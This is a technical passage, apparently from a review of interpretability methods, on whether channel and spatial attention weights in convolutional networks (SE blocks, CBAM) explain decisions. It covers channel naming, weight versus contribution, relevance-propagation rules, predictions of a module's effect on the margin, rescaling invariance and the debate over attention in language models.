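This problem is less serious if networks tend to line up concepts with single channels. Bau and colleagues tested whether they do by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them but preserves the information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80 per cent. Single channels are therefore much better candidates for names than random mixtures, although carefully chosen mixtures might be better still.

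Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for such mixtures. Their method chooses groups of directions $U_k$ according to how much they matter to a class score. If $a$ is the list of channel responses and $c$ describes how strongly the score reacts to each of them, the relevance of group $k$ is

$$R_k = (U_k^{\top}a)^{\top}(U_k^{\top}c).$$

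When the group is a single channel $j$, this reduces to $a_j c_j$, so naming single channels is a special case. For the class "basketball" in a VGG16 network, the method found four groups that the team could interpret as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. An auditor could learn more from these groups than from a list of channel numbers, although people still had to supply the names.

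Sparse autoencoders are a popular alternative to interpreting single channels. These small networks rewrite a layer's responses as a combination of features from a larger set, with only a few features active at a time. Researchers still dispute whether these features are easier to name than single channels. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite studies on both sides and call the results inconclusive. They also built a new test for image features, in which a language model reads captions of the image patches that activate a feature, guesses what the feature detects and predicts its response to other patches. The established measures of interpretability did not correlate with the accuracy of these predictions or with one another.

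Klotz and colleagues found that only their own two measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Larger sets of features matched human labels better but often responded less appropriately when a single attribute changed. People's confidence is also an unreliable guide. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe sparse features from six vision transformers. Participants were most confident about the features from DINOv2, but they agreed least on how to describe them.

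These three studies concern features of large pretrained models, mainly vision transformers, not the channels of an SE-ResNet. Even a reliably named sparse feature would have no channel weight of its own, because the SE block scales individual channels and each feature combines many channels.

### Channels that are physical measurements

An auditor can say what a weighted channel represents when the channel is a measurement that already has a name. Vaze, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Multi-spectral Satellite Data with Convolutional Neural Networks*, placed an SE block directly on images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, which have 12 bands for different wavelengths of light. Each channel weight therefore applies to a known band, such as near-infrared. This holds only at the input, because the first convolution mixes the bands and weights deeper in the network apply to learned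 channels.

Vaze and colleagues trained the network to outline one Australian vineyard and tested it on another. They measured the overlap between its outline and an expert's with the Dice coefficient, which is 100 per cent for a perfect match.

| Choice of bands | Dice (%) |
|---|---|
| Four bands chosen by an expert | 81.15 ± 2.95 |
| All 12 bands | 84.72 ± 1.85 |
| All 12 bands with an SE block | 84.68 ± 1.81 |
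| Best ten runs of an automatic search over sets of bands | 86.53 ± 0.55 |

The SE block made no difference to accuracy. Vaze and colleagues attribute this to the filters in the first layer, which can learn to emphasise particular bands without the block. If they are right, the band weights capture only part of the emphasis the network puts on each band.

The paper describes the attention as learning which bands are most salient, but it does not report the weights. The automatic search had already trained networks on up to 40 different sets of bands, so Vaze and colleagues could have checked whether accuracy fell most when a set lacked a heavily weighted band.

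That comparison would still have a weakness, because a network trained without one band can learn to use a similar one instead. A more direct check would keep the trained network, replace one band at a time with its average value, and compare the resulting drops in accuracy with the attention weights. The same procedure would work for an SE block applied to EEG electrodes or any other set of named sensors.

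### RobIn and the diagnosis of schizophrenia

Clinical attributes also have names, but *RobIn* (Organisciak, Shum and colleagues, 2022) computes their weights in a way that makes them unsuitable for explaining a single patient's diagnosis. Its network distinguishes patients with schizophrenia from patients with other conditions, using psychiatrists' observations of 151 people at a hospital in Lagos. The observations cover 31 attributes, such as speech, mood and concentration, and an SE block assigns a weight to each. In the paper's plotted example, speech appears very important, and past medical history, concentration, short-term memory and EEG results also have high weights.

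A patient's attribute is a single number, so the SE block has no image positions to average over, and RobIn averages over patients instead. If $a_{ij}$ is attribute $j$ of patient $i$, and $b$ is the number of patients in the batch that the network processes together, the squeeze step computes

$$c_j = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} a_{ij}.$$

The block computes the weights from these averages alone, so every patient in the batch gets the same weights. For example, speech has the same weight for a patient with incoherent speech as for one with normal speech. If the network recomputed the averages when in use, a patient's weights would also depend on who else was in the batch, and so could the diagnosis.

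Organisciak and colleagues state that the scores "remain identical for test data", which suggests that they fixed the weights after training. If so, the weights are the same for every patient. Either way, the scores cannot explain why one patient received a diagnosis and another did not.

The paper calls these weights "global" importance and uses a separate mechanism, transformer-style self-attention, to show how particular attributes interact. Its abstract is less precise, presenting the importance scores from both mechanisms as a way for clinicians to "understand how a diagnosis was reached".

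Even as global measures, the weights depend on averages that are hard to interpret, because the team gave each category an arbitrary number. If speech were coded 0 for normal, 1 for mute and 2 for incoherent, an average of 1 could come from a batch of mute patients or an equal mix of normal and incoherent ones. Missing entries also have a code, and most records lack at least one value, so a weight may partly reflect how often clinicians recorded the attribute.

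Organisciak and colleagues erased values at random to see how well the network performed without them, but they did not remove attributes one at a time to test whether the weights show what the network uses. Without that test, the high weight on speech suggests but does not establish that the network uses speech.

A simple remedy, in principle, is for the network to compute the weights from each patient's own attributes, which would produce a separate list for each patient. An auditor might also consider a simpler model such as a decision tree, which a clinician can follow step by step for any patient. With half the data used for training and half for testing, RobIn reached 86.45 per cent accuracy and a decision tree reached 85.49, a difference within the margin of error. However, the tree performed much worse than RobIn when the team added noise to the data.

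### Networks with names built in

Instead of naming channels after training, engineers can build the names into the network. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as "striped belly" or "curved beak", and then computes the class scores from those predictions alone. If the last step is linear, the score of class $y$ is

$$\mathrm{score}_y = \sum_k w_{yk}\,\hat c_k,$$

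where $\hat c_k$ is the predicted strength of concept $k$ and $w_{yk}$ is a learned parameter. Each term has a name and a size, which is much closer to what an auditor wants than a channel weight is.

The main drawback is that people must choose the concepts and usually label them in the training images. The model may lose accuracy if the list omits something useful. It may also encode the missing information in small variations in the concept scores, which would make the concept names misleading. The model can also learn the wrong pattern for a concept that usually appears with something else, as a striped belly might appear with reeds. Images that change one concept at a time can expose this fault, and Klotz and colleagues mention a set of bird images designed to test concept bottleneck models in this way.

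Class-specific filter gates tie channels to classes. During training, the network learns a table of gates with one entry for each pair of filter and class, and a penalty encourages each filter to be used for only a few classes. Unlike a channel weight, a gate doesn't depend on the image. An auditor can see from the table that a filter is used for the class "pug", but not whether it responds to the dog's face or to the sofa beneath it, so the gates alone don't reveal a spurious feature. The separation also discourages classes from sharing useful filters. A fur detector would be useful for many animals, but if their classes can't share it, the network has to learn several versions or classify some animals without one.

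It is unclear how much performance a network must give up for its channels to have single meanings. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of neural networks, describes conflicting results. In the toy models it discusses, networks with more neurons per layer had fewer neurons with several meanings but needed more computation.

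## Does a large weight mean that a channel or region drove the decision?

A large channel weight does not establish that the channel mattered to the decision, even when an auditor knows what the channel responds to. The weight multiplies the channel's response, so its effect depends on that response and on what the later layers do with the product.

### Weight, response and readout

The gap is easiest to see in a network whose last SE block leads straight into global averaging and a linear classifier. Let $u_c$ stand here for the average response of channel $c$ before the block rescales it, so that it is a single number. The classifier has one learned number per channel for each class. Subtracting the competitor's number from the winner's gives a readout parameter $w_c$, which measures how strongly the channel favours the winner over the competitor. If the classifier has no constant terms,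 the margin is

$$m = \sum_c w_c\, s_c\, u_c,$$

and the contribution of channel $c$ is $w_c s_c u_c$. The channel weight $s_c$ is one of three factors. It is also the only one that has to lie between 0 and 1, while the other two can be large, tiny or negative.

An invented example with three channels shows how far apart weight and contribution can be:

| Channel | Weight $s_c$ | Response $u_c$ | Readout $w_c$ | Contribution | Contribution if the weight were 1 |
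|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| C | 0.8 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Margin | | | | 1.09 | 5.10 |

Channel B decides the outcome despite having the lowest weight. Without its contribution, the margin would be −0.71 and the competitor would win. Removing channel A would barely change the margin, and removing channel C would raise it to 1.89, because C favours the competitor. An auditor who ranked the channels by weight would get A, C, B, the reverse of their order by size of contribution.

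Real SE blocks may well produce such mismatches, since Ruan and colleagues found low weights on strongly responding channels in some blocks. But their measurements don't include the readout, so we can't tell from them which of those channels contributed most to any class.

The weight is a better guide when an auditor compares two images on the same channel and the same pair of classes, because the readout parameter is then the same for both images. The auditor still has to check the responses. If they are similar, the channel contributes more, for or against the winning class, in the image with the higher weight.

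### The channel's contribution and the module's effect

The share of channel B's 1.80 that is due to its weight has no unique value, because setting any of the three factors to zero would remove the whole 1.80. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem by dividing the credit for $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the product is still 24, but the numbers receive 12, 6 and 6.

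The auditor can answer the question once they choose a value to compare the weight with. A natural choice is 1, which leaves the channel unchanged. Compared with a weight of 1, B's weight lowered the margin by 4.20, because it cut B's contribution from 6.00 to 1.80. A's weight lowered the margin by 0.01, and C's weight raised it by 0.20, because it weakened a channel that opposed the winner. Together, the three weights reduced the margin from 5.10 to 1.09.

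Channel B was therefore the main reason for the decision, even though the module's largest effect was to weaken B's support. Auditors need to keep these findings apart, because the first describes what would happen if the channel were removed and the second what would happen if the module had left it unchanged.

### Regions

The same reasoning applies to a spatial map. If a CBAM module multiplies position $(i,j)$ by $p_{ij}$ just before the averaging, the position's contribution is

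$$\frac{p_{ij}}{HW}\sum_c w_c\, s_c\, u_c(i,j),$$

where $u_c(i,j)$ is the channel's response at that position. The sum adds up evidence from all channels, and evidence for and against the winner can cancel. Suppose that one position has a map value of 0.9 and its channels supply evidence of 2.0 and −1.9, while another has a map value of 0.4 and evidence of 3.0. Leaving aside the common factor of $1/HW$, their contributions are 0.09 and 1.20. The brighter position on the map did far less for the decision.

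CBAM computes its spatial attention map without regard to which channels responded, so the map contains little information for distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it.

In earlier layers, no fixed readout parameter links a channel to the margin, so both formulas must use the gradient of the margin instead. This gradient measures how much the margin would change for a small change in the response at each position, and it differs from image to image. Grad-CAM builds its heat maps from similar gradients.

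### The path through the weight

The contribution formula holds the weight fixed, but the network computes the weight from the responses. If a channel sets its own weight, its output is $s(u)\,u$, and the product rule gives

$$\frac{d}{du}\big[s(u)\,u\big] = s(u) + s'(u)\,u.$$

An auditor who reads only the weight $s(u)$ misses the second term, the effect of the response on its own weight, which can be as large as the first. Under the hypothetical rule $s(u) = \sigma(2-u)$, the weight falls as the response rises. A response of 2 gets a weight of 0.5, but the derivative of the scaled output is $0.5 - 0.25 \times 2 = 0$, so none of a small increase in the response would pass through, rather than half of it. The scaled output is 0.73 for a response of 1, 1.00 for a response of 2 and 0.81 for a response of 3.

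In an SE block each weight depends on the responses of all the channels, so the effect of channel $j$ on the margin is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial u_j} = w_j s_j + \sum_c w_c\, u_c\, \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial u_j}.$$

A channel can therefore decide an outcome even if its contribution by the earlier formula is zero. Suppose the example also has a channel D with a readout parameter of zero, so that D contributes zero whatever its weight. Suppose too that B's weight would fall from 0.3 to 0.05 if D were inactive. B's contribution would then fall from 1.80 to 0.30, the margin would be −0.41, and the competitor would win.

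This indirect path also upsets a common way of measuring contributions. Gradient × Input multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In a linear network without constant terms, the products add up to the output. They may not when a network contains multipliers that depend on the input, as Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, found in their work on Mamba, an architecture for processing sequences such as text. One of its components is the function $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, which has the same form as a channel that sets its own weight. For a network output $f$,

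$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2.$$

The last term is excess that comes entirely from the path through the multiplier. If $f = y$ and $x = 2$, the output is 1.76, but Gradient × Input gives 2.18.

For an SE block without bias terms, the total has a simple form. Doubling every response doubles every raw score inside the block, and the raw score behind a weight $s_c$ is $\ln\frac{s_c}{1-s_c}$. It follows that

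$$\sum_j u_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial u_j} = \sum_c w_c s_c u_c\left[1 + (1-s_c)\ln\frac{s_c}{1-s_c}\right].$$

The factors in brackets for the weights 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 are about 1.22, 0.41 and 1.28. Multiplying the contributions of A, B and C by these factors and adding the results gives −0.18, although the winning class leads by 1.09. The gradient is correct. If all three responses grew by 1 per cent, B's weight would fall and C's would rise, so the margin would shrink slightly. But an auditor who read the total as a measure of the evidence would conclude that the evidence was against the winning class.

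### Relevance propagation through an SE block

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids this problem by fixing in advance how each kind of layer divides the credit. It starts with a class score or margin and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the pixels. The amounts, called relevance, should keep the same total at every layer. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it added to the output. If $a_j$ is the value of input $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is the learned parameter that connects it to output $k$,

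$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k.$$

In the three-channel example, the channels contribute 0.09, 1.80 and −0.80 to the linear classifier's margin of 1.09. At the SE block, the method has to divide each contribution between the channel's response and its weight.

Chormai and colleagues faced this choice when they applied LRP to NFNets, a family of image classifiers that resemble ResNets and contain SE blocks. They gave all the relevance to the response and none to the weight:

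$$R(u_c) = R(s_c u_c), \qquad R(s_c) = 0.$$

Their software does this by treating the weight as a constant during the backward pass. It leaves the network's output as it was and blocks only the path by which the response affects the weight. (The equation printed alongside the code multiplies the relevance by the weight once more, which would make some of it disappear, but the code passes on the full amount.)

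*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that, for any product of a gate and a signal, treating the gate as a constant assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal. A gate is a multiplier that controls how much of the signal gets through. A constant gate has a derivative of zero, so Gradient × Input assigns it no relevance. The output's derivative with respect to the signal is the gate times the output's derivative with respect to the product. Multiplying this by the signal gives the relevance of the whole product.

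In the example, the rule gives channel B a relevance of 1.80, which already includes the effect of its low weight. The rule assigns no separate relevance to the weight itself. This is sensible, and it means that LRP's explanation is different from the list of channel weights.

When a block has a shortcut connection, LRP also has to divide the relevance between the block's scaled output and its input. In the simplest version of the rule used by Chormai and colleagues, the shares are proportional to the two values. If the input supplies 3 and the scaled output supplies 1, only a quarter of the relevance reaches the SE block. A channel weight of 0.95 doesn't show this split, because it doesn't measure the size of the input that bypasses the block.

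### What a constant weight leaves out

The rule comes from research on LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. An LSTM has gates that control how much of a signal enters its memory, and these gates use the sigmoid, as SE blocks do. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) defended the rule by arguing that gates control the flow of information but are not meant to be information themselves.

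They also argued mathematically that the signal should get all the credit for its product with the gate. One way to assign credit for a product is to compare the current point with the nearest point where the product is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is. The nearest such point has a signal of zero and an unchanged gate, which gives the signal all the credit. This argument treats the gate and the signal as separate inputs, but in an SE block the weights are computed from the same channels that they multiply, so silencing a channel generally changes its own weight and those of other channels.

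The rule did well in tests on LSTMs. Arras and colleagues tested it on a network that rates the sentiment of film reviews, removing up to five words from each of 1,849 sentences in order of relevance. When they removed the most relevant words, the rule identified influential words about as well as a method that deletes one word at a time and records the effect. Three other rules, which gave the gate some of the relevance, did barely better than chance.

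In another test, 50 very small LSTMs learned to add two numbers hidden in a sequence. When all relevance went to the signal, the correlation between each number and its relevance was above 0.999. When relevance was split equally between gate and signal, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.51. The signal-only rule did less well when the networks had more memory cells, and the team suspected that the gates had begun to store the numbers.

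An LRP rule that assigns no relevance to gates can miss an input that matters because it opens a gate. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the final reward in a game where a simulated player moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. They then used LRP to find the events behind the predictions. The network had learned to use the moneybag to open a gate, which then let it count the coins. When the gate received no relevance, all the relevance went to the coins and none to the moneybag. Rules that passed some relevance through the gate did detect the moneybag.

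The same thing could happen in an SE network with a spurious feature. Suppose a hospital's label in the corner of a scan activates a channel that raises the weights on channels for diseased tissue. The label would push the diagnosis towards disease, but LRP that treats the weights as constants would credit the tissue. To find the fault, an auditor could cover the label and run the network twice, once with the channel weights fixed at their original values and once with the weights recomputed. Any difference between the two results would come from the path through the weights.

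Evidence from other architectures is mixed on whether a multiplier should receive relevance. Each Mamba block multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which doubles the relevance computed from ordinary gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues corrected this by halving the relevance, splitting it equally between the two factors, and found that this worked better than treating one factor as constant. In the LSTM tests, however, equal splitting did badly. One possible reason is that Mamba's gate does not stay between 0 and 1 and may carry a signal of its own. An SE weight is closer to an LSTM gate in this respect, but neither team tested SE blocks.

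In transformers, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) matches the measured effects of removing inputs more closely when the attention weights are treated as constants. You et al. compared this approach with passing relevance through the attention weights in BERT, a language model, and found that it had an advantage mainly in the middle and late layers. In earlier layers, passing relevance through the weights could be more helpful.

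For vision transformers, *HiLRP* (2026) reports that treating attention weights as constants preserved 0.82 of the total relevance, compared with 0.29 when relevance also passed through the softmax. But on one of the models, the method that lost more relevance located objects better. These results are for softmax attention, not channel weights, but they are a reason not to choose a rule by how good its heat maps look.

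### Predicting a module's effect on the margin

Puhan and Priya (2026), in *Understanding the Effect of Visual Attention in CNNs*, come closest to testing how attention modules of this kind affect decisions. They asked whether they could predict how much a module would change the margin on a given image, not whether highly weighted channels contributed most.

Let $F$ be the list of all the values that enter the module and $W$ the list of multipliers that it applies to them. The module changes the values by

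$$\delta F = (W - 1) \odot F,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. This extends to every channel and position the comparison with a weight of 1 made earlier. Puhan and Priya ran the later layers on both $F$ and $F + \delta F$ and recorded the actual change in the margin:

$$\Delta M = M(F + \delta F) - M(F).$$

They predicted this change from the gradient $d$ of the margin, which they calculated with the module switched off:

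$$\widehat{\Delta M} = d^{\top}\delta F = \sum_n d_n\,(W_n - 1)\,F_n.$$

The prediction would be exact if the later layers were linear. In many convolutional networks they are piecewise linear, so the output changes linearly with the input as long as no ReLU switches between passing and blocking its input. The prediction becomes unreliable when $\delta F$ is large enough to switch many ReLUs.

Puhan and Priya also defined a Decision Alignment Score, which measures only whether the module's change points in a direction that raises the margin:

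$$\Psi = \frac{d^{\top}\delta F}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert\delta F\rVert}.$$

The score runs from −1, directly against the target class, to 1, directly in its favour. In the three-channel example, $d$ is the list of readout parameters and $\delta F$ is $(-0.05, -2.8, -0.4)$. The predicted change of −4.01 is exact because the classifier is linear. The score is about −0.89, so the module works strongly against the target class, even though that class wins.

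Puhan and Priya ran their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour images in 100 classes. They trained five networks with CBAM or SimAM in every block: ResNet-18, ResNet-20, ResNet-50, ResNet-56 and MobileNetV2. In each network they switched off only the final module. They also trained versions of ResNet-18 with a single module at the end of one of the four stages. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual changes on the test images, and the average size of the error in units of the margin.

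| Module tested | CBAM: correlation | CBAM: mean error | SimAM: correlation | SimAM: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Final, ResNet-20 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Final, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.91 |
| Final, ResNet-56 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Final, MobileNetV2 | 0.90 | 3.70 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Single, stage 1 | −0.04 | 11.16 | −0.16 | 21.67 |
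| Single, stage 2 | 0.68 | 14.39 | 0.28 | 7.45 |
| Single, stage 3 | 0.77 | 5.32 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Single, stage 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The predictions were nearly perfect for the last module of a ResNet-18 and useless for a module in the first stage, as expected from the network's structure. After the last module, the signal passes through a fixed rescaling, the addition of the shortcut, one ReLU, the averaging and the linear classifier. With so little non-linearity left, a linear prediction has to be close. The correlation of 1.00 for this module confirms that the end of the network is almost linear, but we can learn little about attention from it.

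A module in the first stage has most of the network after it. On average, the CBAM module there switched about 30 per cent of the later ReLUs, compared with 6 per cent for the final module of the ResNet-18 with CBAM throughout. But the share of switched ReLUs is only a rough guide to accuracy. SimAM's final module in ResNet-20 switched 18 per cent of the later ReLUs, and the correlation was still 0.99.

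CBAM can shrink values substantially, which may add to the difficulty. If a channel weight and a spatial map entry are both 0.5, the module removes three quarters of the value. Switching off the module therefore gives later layers stronger inputs than they received in training, so the "before" margin may itself come from a network operating outside its training conditions.

The stage 2 result for CBAM shows why a correlation is not enough. Predicted and actual changes had the same sign on 98.74 per cent of the images and a correlation of 0.68, but the average error was 14.39. An auditor could have trusted the direction of the prediction but not its size. Agreement in sign can also mislead. In stage 1, the signs agreed on 74 per cent of images although the correlation was close to zero, which can happen if most actual changes have the same sign and most predictions share it.

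The Decision Alignment Score followed a similar pattern. Its correlation with the actual change was between 0.87 and 0.98 for the final modules and close to zero or slightly negative in stage 1. For CBAM in stage 2 it was only 0.17, compared with 0.68 for the full prediction, so the sizes of the gradient and of the module's change added information beyond their direction.

Attention can have a predictable effect without improving accuracy. The effect was almost perfectly predictable in ResNet-18 with a single CBAM module in stage 4, but this network classified 76.45 per cent of test images correctly, slightly fewer than the 76.88 per cent for the same network without attention.

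### Why the result does not validate the weights

The successful prediction combines the multipliers, the values they multiply and the gradient. Puhan and Priya did not test the multipliers alone, so their correlations do not show whether an auditor can judge importance from a channel weight or a spatial map.

The multipliers might contribute very little to the prediction. If a module multiplied every value by 0.5, the predicted change would be $-\tfrac{1}{2}\,d^{\top}F$. This prediction could match the actual change perfectly on every image, even though the multipliers would never vary and so would carry no information about any image. One could test how much the pattern of weights matters by replacing each multiplier with the module's average and measuring how much worse the prediction becomes.

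The experiments also test one total per image, summed over all channels and positions, but an auditor usually wants to know which channel or region was responsible. The individual terms in the sum would give that breakdown. They are probably reliable in a nearly linear late layer, but this would need a separate test that removes one channel at a time and compares the measured effect with the predicted one. For CBAM, the total also combines the channel weights with the spatial map, so it cannot show which of them changed the margin. The experiments did not include SE blocks.

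Puhan and Priya measured the margin of the true class over its strongest competitor, which requires a verified label. Auditors of networks in use often do not have one. Even with a label, when the network is wrong, this margin describes the class it should have predicted, while the auditor may want to know why it predicted the wrong one. The predicted class could easily be used instead, but Puhan and Priya did not report results for it.

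They also chose the competitor with the module switched off and kept it fixed. Suppose a photograph shows a pug and the strongest competitor without the module is "bulldog". Switching the module on could increase the lead of "pug" over "bulldog" but raise the score for "sofa" above both. The measured margin would improve even though the network would now wrongly answer "sofa".

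## Can the same decisions come with different weights?

Two networks can give identical scores for every image and still have different channel weights, because the later layers receive only the product of each channel's weight and response. An auditor who ranks channels by weight could therefore get different rankings from the two networks.

### Rescaling one channel

Take a trained network with an SE block, and choose a channel $c$ and a positive number $m$. An engineer could change the network in three places:

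1. Multiply the channel's response by $m$ in the layer before the block. In a plain convolutional layer, this means multiplying the filter's learned numbers by $m$. In a ResNet, a normalisation step after the convolution would undo that change, so the engineer multiplies the learned scale and shift of the normalisation step instead.
2. Divide by $m$ the parameters in $W_1$ that multiply this channel's average.
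3. Divide the block's final weight for this channel by $m$.

The channel's average is now $m z_c$. If $W_1^{(c)}$ is the column of $W_1$ for this channel, then

$$\frac{W_1^{(c)}}{m}\,(m z_c) = W_1^{(c)} z_c,$$

so the bottleneck receives the same numbers as before and the weights of all the other channels stay the same. For channel $c$ itself,

$$\frac{s_c}{m}\,(m u_c) = s_c u_c,$$

so the later layers also receive the same values. This holds for every image, and every score, margin and mistake of the network is unchanged.

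In the earlier three-channel example, channel A had a weight of 0.9, a response of 0.5 and a readout parameter of 0.2. With $m = 10$, its response rises to 5 and its weight falls to 0.09, from the highest of the three to the lowest. Its contribution is still $0.2 \times 0.09 \times 5 = 0.09$.

The same changes work for CBAM's channel step, because multiplying a channel by $m$ multiplies both its maximum and its average by $m$. CBAM's spatial map is less open to such changes, because a convolution applies the same filter at every position, so an engineer cannot strengthen one position in the preceding layer and compensate in the map. They could multiply all channels by $m$ and divide the whole map by $m$, but the ratio between any two positions in the map would stay the same.

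*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews three criteria that Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020 for testing whether an explanation is faithful. One is that the explanation should not change between functionally equivalent versions of a model. Raw channel weights fail this criterion because rescaling can change them without changing the model's outputs. The contribution $w_c s_c u_c$ meets it.

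### Limits of the argument

The third change takes the network outside the standard design. With $m = 10$, the weight is a sigmoid divided by 10 and can never exceed 0.1. To produce $s_c/m$ with a plain sigmoid, the block would need a raw score of

$$\ln\frac{s_c}{m - s_c},$$

and $W_2$, which only adds up multiples of its inputs, cannot in general bend the raw scores in this way for every image.

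There are two exceptions. If a channel gets the same weight on every image, a block with bias terms can replace that weight with any other value between 0 and 1, and the preceding layer can compensate exactly. Very small weights can also be rescaled approximately, because the sigmoid is close to an exponential there and subtracting $\ln m$ from the raw score divides the weight by about $m$. With $m = 2$, this turns a weight of 0.05 into 0.026, about half, but it turns 0.9 into 0.82. With a plain sigmoid, the size of a weight is therefore much more arbitrary in channels whose weights hardly vary than in channels whose weights vary widely.

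Training may also favour some scales over others. Engineers often add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. If the learned scale before the block is $a$ and the column of $W_1$ has length $b$, rescaling changes their part of the penalty from $a^2 + b^2$ to

$$m^2a^2 + \frac{b^2}{m^2},$$

which is smallest when $m^2 = b/a$. The penalty thus prefers one scale, but that scale depends on the sizes of the parameters and not on how much the channel matters. Channels that start training with similar scales may also keep them. In practice, the weights of different channels may be roughly comparable, but an auditor can't take this for granted.

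The product of weight and response can also change while the decisions stay the same. Suppose the engineer makes the first two changes, leaves the weight and its plain sigmoid alone, and divides the next layer's parameters for the channel by $m$. (In a ResNet, they would have to rescale the channel throughout the stage, because the shortcut shares it.) Channel A now has a weight of 0.9, a response of 5 and a readout parameter of 0.02. Its contribution is still 0.09, but the product of weight and response has risen from 0.45 to 4.5. Only a measure that includes the later layers is unaffected by every such change.

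### Comparing a weight with its own average

An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing a channel's weight with its own average over many images, and not with the weights of other channels. If $\bar s_c$ is this average, the factor $m$ cancels:

$$\frac{s_c/m}{\bar s_c/m} = \frac{s_c}{\bar s_c}.$$

Suppose channel A's weight averages 0.88 and channel B's averages 0.10. If A's weight is 0.9 and B's is 0.3 for a particular input, A's is close to its average, but B's is three times its average. An auditor who looked only at the raw weights would focus on A.

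If a channel's weight averages 0.95, it can never rise much above that, however unusual the image. Dividing the difference from the average by the standard deviation works better for such channels, and it also removes $m$. An auditor can use either figure to see that the block treated a channel unusually in this image, but not whether the channel supported the decision.

### The dispute over attention in language models

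Researchers who study language models have argued since 2019 about whether different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, and what it means if they can. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly tested LSTMs that read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. Softmax attention then forms a weighted average of these vectors. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction.

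The study measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention's correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, and its correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with gradients was only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. When a simpler network processed each word separately before the attention step, the figure for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

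For the other test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely moved, even when one word had held a large share of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals without changing the output by more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the prediction was the same. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classed as describing diabetes, where moving attention away from the few telling words did change the prediction.

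Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In recurrent models that attend over sentences, neither removing the highest-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of the texts. Removing the highest-weighted sentence did usually have the larger effect.

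Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, ranked by either attention or gradient, until the decision changed. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace had reported but objected to their experiments with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text and independently of the parameters that normally compute them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one possible explanation, so a second set of weights does not rule out the first.

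One of the checks they proposed was to retrain each model with equal weights on all words. On news articles the F1 score, a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so this dataset could not show whether attention explains a model's decisions. In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did matter there. They also retrained the models from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights were stable for short film reviews but differed a good deal from run to run for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found for those patients less surprising.

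Another check used the attention weights of a trained LSTM in a simple network that processes each word separately. On long film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contained information about which words matter that another model could use.

Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that developers can also train attention to mislead a reader while keeping the predictions almost the same. The simple network mostly performed poorly when guided by such weights, scoring only 0.700 on the long film reviews. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and they advised caution for anyone who wants a single faithful explanation.

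*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for words should use attention rather than the many methods designed to produce them.

### What carries over to channel weights

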